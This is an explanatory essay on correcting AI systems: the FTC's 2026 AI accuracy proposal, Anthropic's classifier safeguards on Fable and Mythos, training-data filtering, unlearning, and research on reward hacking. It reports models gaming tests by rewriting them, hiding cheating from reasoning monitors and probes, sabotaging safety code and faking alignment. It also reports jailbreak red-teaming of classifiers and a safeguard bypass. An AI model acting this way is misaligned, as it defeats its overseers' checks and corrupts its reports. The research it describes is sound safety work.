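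Groups with different politics objected to the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), the organisation for which Richard Seymour criticised the government's job test a generation earlier, asked the FTC to withdraw it in a letter that eight other rights groups signed. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, responded with its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). The institute shares the FTC's worry that companies will face a patchwork of state rules, but it wants Congress to address the problem and opposes federal policing of algorithms' output.

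The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presents the policy as a defence against "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and a way to support American dominance in AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies says in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical questions. Arnold & Porter think some companies may welcome a federal argument against state laws.

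The best argument for the proposal is that users usually cannot detect steering. Someone who asks for a picture of a Viking may know enough to distrust the result, but someone who asks which of two medicines is safer may have no way to tell that the developer steered the answer. This argument for requiring honesty applies whether the developer's aim is progressive, conservative or commercial.

### What disclosure can do

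Disclosure matters only if users would otherwise be misled, and the FTC has offered little evidence of what users believe. In a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, Bilal Sayyed (2026) points out that when a company's words do not clearly imply a promise, the FTC's own policy requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers inferred one. According to the joint comment, the proposal contains no survey, study or complaint data. The comment adds that "safe, accurate, and secure" and "truth-seeking" are different promises, so the advertising the FTC quotes suggests that companies compete by giving their models different aims. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major developers tell their customers and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for enforcement.

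EPIC argues that consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so obeying those laws cannot deceive them. It cites a July 2026 poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that the AI they use in hiring, lending and housing does not discriminate. The poll is good evidence that many people would approve of such corrections, but it doesn't show that they would know when a company had made one. An applicant can expect lawful treatment without knowing that someone adjusted the scores, much as employers in the 1980s did not know the size of the adjustment to the government's test.

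The FTC's proposal would let a company steer its outputs if it disclosed the steering, whereas section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test results by race or sex even if they do so openly. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that the proposal emphasizes disclosure over prohibition. The National Academies committee's plan to label adjusted scores would probably have satisfied the FTC. A vendor that openly set a lower pass mark for one group today would be honest under section 5, but it would breach section 106 if its software counts as a test. Section 106 is also a binding statute about employment, while the FTC's proposal is an agency's non-binding view about AI products of every kind.

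Arnold & Porter ask whether a company could satisfy the proposal by giving notice that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law, and the proposal gives no clear answer. The joint comment objects to making a company announce that it has put ideology before accuracy, because that forces it to take the government's side in an argument about its own values. The groups prefer factual disclosures: the sources of the training data, the text of the system prompt and, once researchers have better standard tests, the results of those tests. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts.

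A published system prompt would have given users more information than a general warning. If Gemini's correction was an instruction to vary people's ethnicity, anyone reading it could have seen that it made no exception for historical images. But a system prompt cannot reveal a tendency trained into the model's weights, and the developer may not know about it either. The preference for Black names in most of the résumé-screening models that Gao and colleagues tested is probably an example. The FTC's theory covers only deliberate steering, so it would not apply to such a tendency, and a disclosure rule could not help until someone had tested for the tendency.

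## Filters on dangerous knowledge

The case for an output filter is strongest when a correct answer could be dangerous. A virologist working on a vaccine and someone planning an attack might ask the same question about a virus, and an accurate reply would help them both. The danger comes from some of the people who ask, rather than from a fault in the model such as a tendency to mark down women's résumés.

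### One model with two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the 5.2 system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), writes that the two differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, likewise describes "two configurations" of one model.

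Fable's users mostly notice its safeguards when they ask about the guarded subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Anthropic's help page about Fable 5 and 5.1 says automated checks run on every request and the switch to a weaker model is meant to be visible.

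The safeguards reduce Fable's performance on general scientific work very little. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos scored 75.3%. For cyberattack scenarios and protein design, Anthropic published only Mythos's scores, so readers cannot tell how much the filter reduces Fable's ability in the subjects it is meant to guard.

A filter leaves the model's full capability in place. Mowshowitz quotes an account of an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model's help had clear limits, but a company would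 still not want to offer that help to everyone.

### A dangerous capability and a bad disposition

A capability is something a model can do when asked, while a disposition is something it tends to do. A chemist who knows how to make a poison has a dangerous capability, but has a bad disposition only if inclined to use it. The two call for different remedies. Retraining a model that favors one of two identical applicants could improve it for every user, but removing a model's knowledge of viruses would make it less useful to vaccine researchers.

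Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of how closely the good and bad uses overlap. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who want to cause harm can exploit this overlap by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

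A developer could instead train the model to refuse such questions, and Anthropic uses safety training as well. But a refusal that depends only on the text of the question treats the vaccine researcher and the attacker alike if they use the same words. Telling them apart takes outside information, such as proof that the researcher works at a real laboratory. Once the developer has checked this proof, it can relax the filter for that customer without training a second model.

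This argument does not extend to a model that misbehaves on its own. Fable's filter looks for particular subjects, and a model that cheated on a programming task would never mention them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which describes Anthropic's method, suggests that developers could write new rules to cover misaligned behaviour too. Such a filter would need a rule for every form the misbehaviour might take, whereas a filter on weapons knowledge can start from a fairly well-defined list of subjects.

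### How the filter works

The filter is itself a language model, usually a smaller one, trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. Sharma and colleagues built theirs in four steps.

1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the filter should allow and what it should block. In the chemistry version, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and obtaining restricted chemicals is not.
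2. A language model without safety training writes thousands of questions and answers that fall under each rule. Other software rewords and translates them, so that the filter does not learn to recognise only one way of asking.
3. The developer trains one classifier on the questions and another on the answers. The second estimates, after each word or part of a word, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer midway if the estimate gets too high.
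4. The developer chooses how high is too high. A lower threshold catches more dangerous answers and also blocks more innocent ones.

The written rules make the filter quick to change. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules over several weeks with advice from outside experts. It then used them to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier, which did not require changing Fable itself.

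The 2025 design had a weakness, which was that the second classifier saw the answer without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. They then put a much cheaper check in front of it, called a linear probe, which uses the numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. At its simplest, the probe calculates

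probability of harm = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of the model's internal activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe has learned, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so that a single alarming word would not be enough to flag an answer. When the probe's score is high, the full classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores in roughly equal parts.

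The probe uses the model's internal activations, as Karvonen and Marks did when they edited out race and sex from résumé screening. But it only reads the activations, so the model would have written the same answer without it.

### What the filter stops and what it costs

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

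An improved version, which guarded against chemical weapons questions, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and needed 23.7% more computing. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the same model with safety training alone blocked 14%. This comparison makes the filter look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had kept only attacks that worked on a model with no safety training, and nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking the improved version. Even so, adding a filter did far more on this task than training the model to be disposed to refuse.

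A filter that lets some answers through can still be useful if an attacker needs many of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project that requires a series of steps, with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, which was roughly their best attacker's success rate. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at all of ten steps is about 0.6% (0.6^10). But a strategy that works on one question often works on the next, which is why the researchers paid for general strategies rather than single answers.

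The 2026 study compared four designs. Its figures for computing are relative to the older type of filter, not to the model being guarded.

| Design | Computing | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
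| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The last design uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the second. The failure figures are less certain because they rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 cases. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the older design refused only 0.073% when they rebuilt it, so most of that improvement apparently did not come from the new design. Filters can still be defeated. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in mid-2026 with a new classifier after someone bypassed its earlier safeguards.

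A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million requests. If ten of those million requests came from people planning harm, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes. Like the errors of the government's job test, these mistakes affect some people more than others. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will probably never trigger the filter, but a toxicologist may trigger it every day.

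Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that caught almost all biology questions. The company knew most of the people affected would be legitimate users, but it thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the model by weeks or months. The August 2026 update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Fable still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

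When a filter wrongly flags a harmless question, handing it to a weaker model does less harm than refusing, since the user still gets an answer. Verification helps professionals who need more than the weaker model can provide. It works best for established laboratories and companies, and a student or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer could also keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch that differed only in what the researchers had removed from their training text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

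The researchers began with 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons and had a language model extract a list of telltale terms. Software then searched the training text for documents that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version of the filter deleted every such document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training run and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. The two-step search used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

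The usual test for dangerous knowledge consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

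O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering held up far better than the best existing safeguards applied after training, which people can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

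Removing the data did not stop the models from using facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. This matters for any model that can search the web, although a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. Circuit breaking did stop the models from using supplied facts, so the two methods work better together. But every combination failed when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the facts.

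The same limitation could be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights and let trusted users connect the model to a restricted database. That would divide users much as Fable and Mythos do, except that the ordinary version would have little dangerous knowledge to release if its filter failed.

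It is less clear that the approach would work on a model like Mythos. The experiment tested whether small models could recall facts, while Anthropic worries about a model that outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks. A stronger model might work out missing facts from related ones, as Jeff Wu predicted in 2021. Cybersecurity knowledge seems even harder to filter, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing the program well.

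### Why removing data works for facts but not for toxicity

These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that a model trained on some abusive text was easier to steer away from toxicity than one trained on none. O'Brien and colleagues found that another set of models, trained without toxic text, was not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour.

The researchers hypothesise that models learn facts and tendencies from different places in the training text. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that misses those documents will not know it. Being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from almost anywhere in the text. It may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. The hypothesis fits both sets of results, and it implies that a developer cannot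 remove a bad disposition by deleting the worst examples of it.

### Unlearning that hides what it should erase

A company that has already trained a model would have to start again to leave something out, which is expensive. Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, usually through further training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of success:

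- **Suppression:** the model no longer gives the information in reply to ordinary questions, but may still hold it in its weights.
- **Attenuation:** the knowledge is weaker, though someone could recover part of it.
- **True forgetting:** the model behaves like one that never had the material in its training data.

Most methods that work by further training fall into the survey's lowest category. An earlier review, *SoK* (2025), likewise concluded that existing approaches tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. After a little training on related but harmless text, models can recover what they had supposedly forgotten.

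*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes one way this can happen. During unlearning, some of the network's units learn to suppress the unwanted knowledge without erasing it. If later training disturbs those units, the knowledge comes back. Retraining a model on some of the forgotten material can also bring back parts that weren't in the new training. Such a method changes the weights, but the result is still close to an output correction.

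Newer methods may do better. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), most unlearning changes the strongest patterns in a model's internal activations, which are also the easiest for further training to restore. A method that targets weaker patterns allowed much less recovery on tests of biology and cybersecurity knowledge, with little harm to unrelated abilities. However, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that methods which steer a model's activations sometimes make it produce nonsense without cleanly removing the target.

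### When anyone can download the model

All of Fable's protection depends on Anthropic keeping the weights private. Requests pass through the company's computers, where the classifiers run, and users cannot switch them off. If a company publishes its weights, anybody can run the model on their own machine without the filter. The company cannot recall those copies, update their safeguards, or see how people use them. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

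The only protection that counts for a published model is the absence of dangerous knowledge from its weights. Safety training and most kinds of unlearning give little protection, because a user can train them away. Leaving the knowledge out gives more, and O'Brien and colleagues present it mainly as a safeguard for such models, though they are careful about how much protection it gives. Their longest attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone able to run 100 steps of training could almost certainly run many thousands. They think obtaining good training material would be harder. The harmless data and tests they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

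A company that keeps its model's weights private can add a filter to a model trained without dangerous knowledge, and can correct either one later. If it publishes the weights, it has to get the training data right before release, and the main evidence for filtering training data comes from small models and tests of factual recall.

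## Reward hacking: penalising the visible cheat or changing what is learned

Reward hacking means using a trick to earn a high training score without doing the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A filter for dangerous subjects would not detect a model that cheats on a programming task.

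In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a simple example from an arithmetic game. The model receives two files. One contains numbers, a target and a blank for a formula, and the other contains the test that checks the formula. If the numbers are 3, 7 and 8 and the target is 29, an honest model fills in 3 × 7 + 8. A cheating model can rewrite the test so that it accepts anything, or change the target to a number it can reach. All three approaches pass the test and earn the same reward. The researchers also calculated whether each formula solved the original problem, but they did not use the result in training.

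Before the reinforcement learning, the models imitated about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of these contained unrequested cheats. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. After imitating the solutions, it learned to cheat within 100 training steps and eventually cheated on 96% of problems. It also cheated more on ordinary programming problems, where the share of cheats among its solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. There it copied expected answers into its program instead of rewriting the test, so it had apparently learned something broader than one exploit.

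### Punishing the written intention

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some write plainly that they are going to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read the reasoning of another that was working on coding tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that this caught far more cheating than checking actions alone.

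Baker and colleagues then made the monitor part of the training, so that the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues recount that, under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating at a high rate but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

The monitor could penalise only cheating that the model wrote about, so the model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Unmentioned cheating also earned the reward for passing the tests, which honest attempts at hard problems often missed. The model could learn this without planning it. Its attempts varied at random, and in some it cheated without mentioning it. Those attempts scored highest, so training made them more common.

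Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give figures that show when hiding pays. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could cheat on by replacing the tests. The model earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that ran, and lost 3 points if a monitor flagged the attempt. The average rewards were therefore

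cheating = 3.5 − 3*d*

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*f*

where *d* is the share of cheats that the monitor catches, *s* is the share of problems the model can solve honestly, and *f* is the share of honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flags. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a model that solves 35% of the problems, cheating earns 0.8 and honesty 1.25. But if the model finds a style of cheating that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time, cheating earns more.

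That is roughly what happened with real monitors. Wong and colleagues monitored a small model with either a larger language model that judged its answers or a probe that read its internal activations. In most runs, the small model still learned to cheat. As it changed how it presented its cheats, the judge became less accurate, and so did three other judges not used in training when they were tested on the same answers. With the probe, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes. Later, its activations shifted so that the probe no longer detected the cheating.

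For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these worked at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes give the model no pattern to learn. A developer who tests a monitor only before training will therefore overestimate how well it will work.

### When penalties do reduce cheating

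Khalifa and colleagues had more success with penalties. They started with Qwen2.5-7B after it had imitated the contaminated solutions, and deducted a quarter, a half or three quarters of the reward for each cheat. Cheating fell below 20%, larger penalties reduced it more, and the model kept getting better at solving the problems without cheating. Increasing the deduction also lowered the cheating rate on the ordinary programming problems, where no penalty applied, from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another.

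The most likely reason for the different result is how cheats were detected. Every cheat in the arithmetic game involved changing a file that the model should have left alone, so a program could catch it by comparing the files before and after. No explanation from the model could affect that comparison, so *d* in the formula stayed at 1 throughout training. Wong and colleagues' monitors had to interpret the answers, and the model could learn to produce answers that they misread.

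A penalty also works better when the model can often succeed honestly. On the hardest problem set in Wong and colleagues' experiments, the model at first solved only about 20% of problems. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, it has to catch 90% of cheats to make honesty the better choice on that set. On the easiest set, where the model at first solved 49%, catching 61% is enough. Easier problems helped even without a monitor, with 60% of unmonitored runs learning to cheat on the easiest set compared with all of them on the hardest.

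Light or rare penalties did not stop the model from learning to cheat. Very heavy penalties made it cheat less, but in 40% of the runs with the heaviest probe-based penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign the monitoring for two other tasks. In one, the model wrote short biographies and could cheat by inventing facts, which earned it points for detail. A basic judge did not reduce this cheating. Combining easier subjects with a stronger judge that flagged more answers lowered the rate of cheating by 86 percentage points, to its level before training. The improved probe lowered it by only 9 points.

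Removing the cheats before training can work even better. When Khalifa and colleagues deleted the 1.2% of solutions that were contaminated, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. The developer needs a reliable way to identify every cheat, but has to identify them only once.

Forbidding the cheat in the instructions is easier but less effective. A strict prohibition stopped the cheating in *Countdown-Code*, but the model also stopped solving any problems. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating in four models without preventing it. The models' reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing, and one model described its own cheating as a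 way of preventing reward hacking.

### How cheating spreads to other misbehaviour

Learning to cheat on programming tests can change how a model behaves in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing several ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training programme on which those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to sabotage code for safety research, cooperate with malicious users, and pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

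The researchers then tried ordinary safety training, using prompts that looked like conversations with a chatbot. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes a series of actions. This training rewards good behaviour in chats, so a model that behaves well everywhere gets no more reward than one that behaves well only in chats. Training against racial bias had a similar limit. It improved models' answers about named groups more than their treatment of people who write in a dialect.

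Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises three remedies that worked. The developer can prevent the cheating, make the safety training more varied, or use "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the cheat is acceptable.

Attempts in 2026 to reproduce the spread had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The models regularly learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. It appeared most clearly in a test where the model works as a trading assistant at a firm that will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can fabricate a violation. The table shows the runs in which models that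 had read about the tricks beforehand learned to cheat.

| Model | Fabricated a violation | Misaligned answers to chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 2.7% |

These models had no chat-based safety training after they learned to cheat, so such training cannot explain the contrast between the columns. Chat questions may be a poor way to find this kind of misbehaviour, even when nobody has trained the model to do well on them.

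Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the spread from cheating to broader misalignment and the inoculation remedy. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests and averaged ten measures of misalignment into a score. Runs in which the model learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs in which it learned to cheat with one scored about the same as runs in which it never learned to cheat.

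Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no spread from cheating on tasks to wider misbehaviour. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide variety of tasks that offered many ways to cheat, without describing any tricks beforehand. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and one of its tricks was to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. But training made essentially no difference to how either model did on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests of wider misbehaviour. The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general character. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers had them imitate insecure code.

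A developer therefore can't assume that a model that cheats will misbehave elsewhere, or that it won't. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents in earlier experiments may have taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait, which they then associated with a malicious character. This would also explain why changing what the cheat means could matter.

### Why permission can stop the spread

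*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a seemingly perverse way to protect a model, which is to tell it to misbehave during training. In a harmless example, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learned both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

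Training changes the weights to make the example answers more probable. If the instruction already makes Spanish probable, the Spanish in the answers changes the weights little. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more probable, so the model has to learn to use them. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure for a general change.

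The same reasoning applies to cheating. If the instructions forbid a trick but training rewards it, the model learns to do what it knows its developers do not want, and that tendency could affect its behaviour in many other situations. If the instructions permit the trick, the model can earn the same reward without disobeying. It still learns to cheat, but training does less to teach it to disregard people's wishes. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite, telling their models in the strongest terms that cheating was evil while still rewarding it. This did not produce broad misbehaviour either, so a conflict with instructions is not enough by itself to cause it.

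The effect of inoculation depends on the instruction and the kind of training. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, it stopped the spread, but the model still cheated. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that it can also reduce cheating itself. They trained models to imitate programs that passed only the visible test, using prompts that asked for exactly that kind of program. When the request was removed after training, these models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same programs without it.

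The method is sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues also used it against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, and found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between .57 and .90 in four of the five cases tested.

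An inoculated model may also retain the trait. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in models they had inoculated. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written instruction with an invented label that ordinary text does not reproduce. The label reduced cheating further in two of three models, but a written description of the cheat could still bring it back in two of the three.

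Jose and Stastny tried to give the permission before training began. They gave Llama about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheats. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of models that had not been given the documents.

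The documents had changed the model's stated beliefs without breaking the link between cheating and other bad behaviour, which it had presumably learned in pre-training. In another test, the researchers used documents to associate cheating with a style of moral reasoning that weighs only consequences. Learning to cheat then made the model reason that way more often. So documents could create a new association but not override an old one, at least at this scale, and questioning the model about its beliefs would not have revealed the difference.

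Teaching a model good character first has not prevented cheating either. Khursheed and colleagues trained the small model GPT-OSS 20b on principles that included never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks. Without the principles, the same rewards raised the model's cheating rate on one set of impossible problems from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the principles also learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats. However, they still cheated less than models without the principles on written tasks unlike those in the training.

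### Steering a trait at run time or during training

Inoculation uses words to supply the unwanted trait during training. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, did something similar with a model's internal activations. A persona vector, *v*, is the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, and a developer finds it much as Karvonen and Marks found the direction for race in résumé-screening models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how the developer can then change an activation *h* while the model is running:

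*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Suppressing a trait at run time leaves the weights unchanged, as the edit for race does. Preventative steering instead adds the trait vector only during training. Because the vector supplies the sycophancy in the training examples, the weights don't have to change as much to produce it.

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, in follow-up experiments. Tang, Murillo and colleagues checked this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), using three models of 7 to 14 billion weights. Training on examples of sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the effect of the strongest preventative steering and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench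 test.

| Model and trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

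MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.1 points as the researchers increased the steering, which supports the claim about general ability. The steering affected the traits much less than the name "preventative" suggests. Steering against hallucination changed the models' willingness to answer harmful requests more than it changed hallucination. Most of these side effects were improvements, but steering against sycophancy made Llama slightly less safe. A developer who checked only the target trait and the MMLU score would have missed both the improvements and the decline in safety.

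Run-time steering reduced trait scores to below 6% in every model, usually with little harm to the answers' coherence. The exception was Llama steered against hallucination, whose coherence score fell to 40%. The comparison is unfair because Tang and colleagues applied run-time steering to the original models, whose trait scores were already only 4% to 34%. They also ran each setting only once.

Another change to training had a larger effect on cheating itself. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that discourages unwanted behaviour across different instructions. A model trained without this term learned to cheat on 49.8% of coding tasks under the instructions used in training. Adding the term cut cheating to almost zero under four sets of instructions, and the model kept most of its accuracy gain. Holding the model close to its starting point also stopped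 the cheating, but its accuracy stayed within 3 points of where it began.

### When other agents see a rejected cheat

Companies now run groups of agents that read and build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, to test whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks and required agents to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, which were often labelled as accepted or rejected.

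| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Rejection evidently helped, since far fewer agents copied a rejected cheat than an accepted one. But cheating was still about five times as common as among agents working alone, and in experiments where software added the labels automatically, most agents copied even a rejected cheat.

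An incentive to hide cannot explain this, because nobody was training these agents. Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, which they often gave as their reason for copying. The second is that the record shows them a working method, and it does so just as clearly when the cheat was rejected. As in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the correction changed how the cheat was judged but left the method available.

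The effect was partly temporary. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The tendency seems to have depended mostly on what was in the conversation, so tests of a single agent working alone would have missed it.

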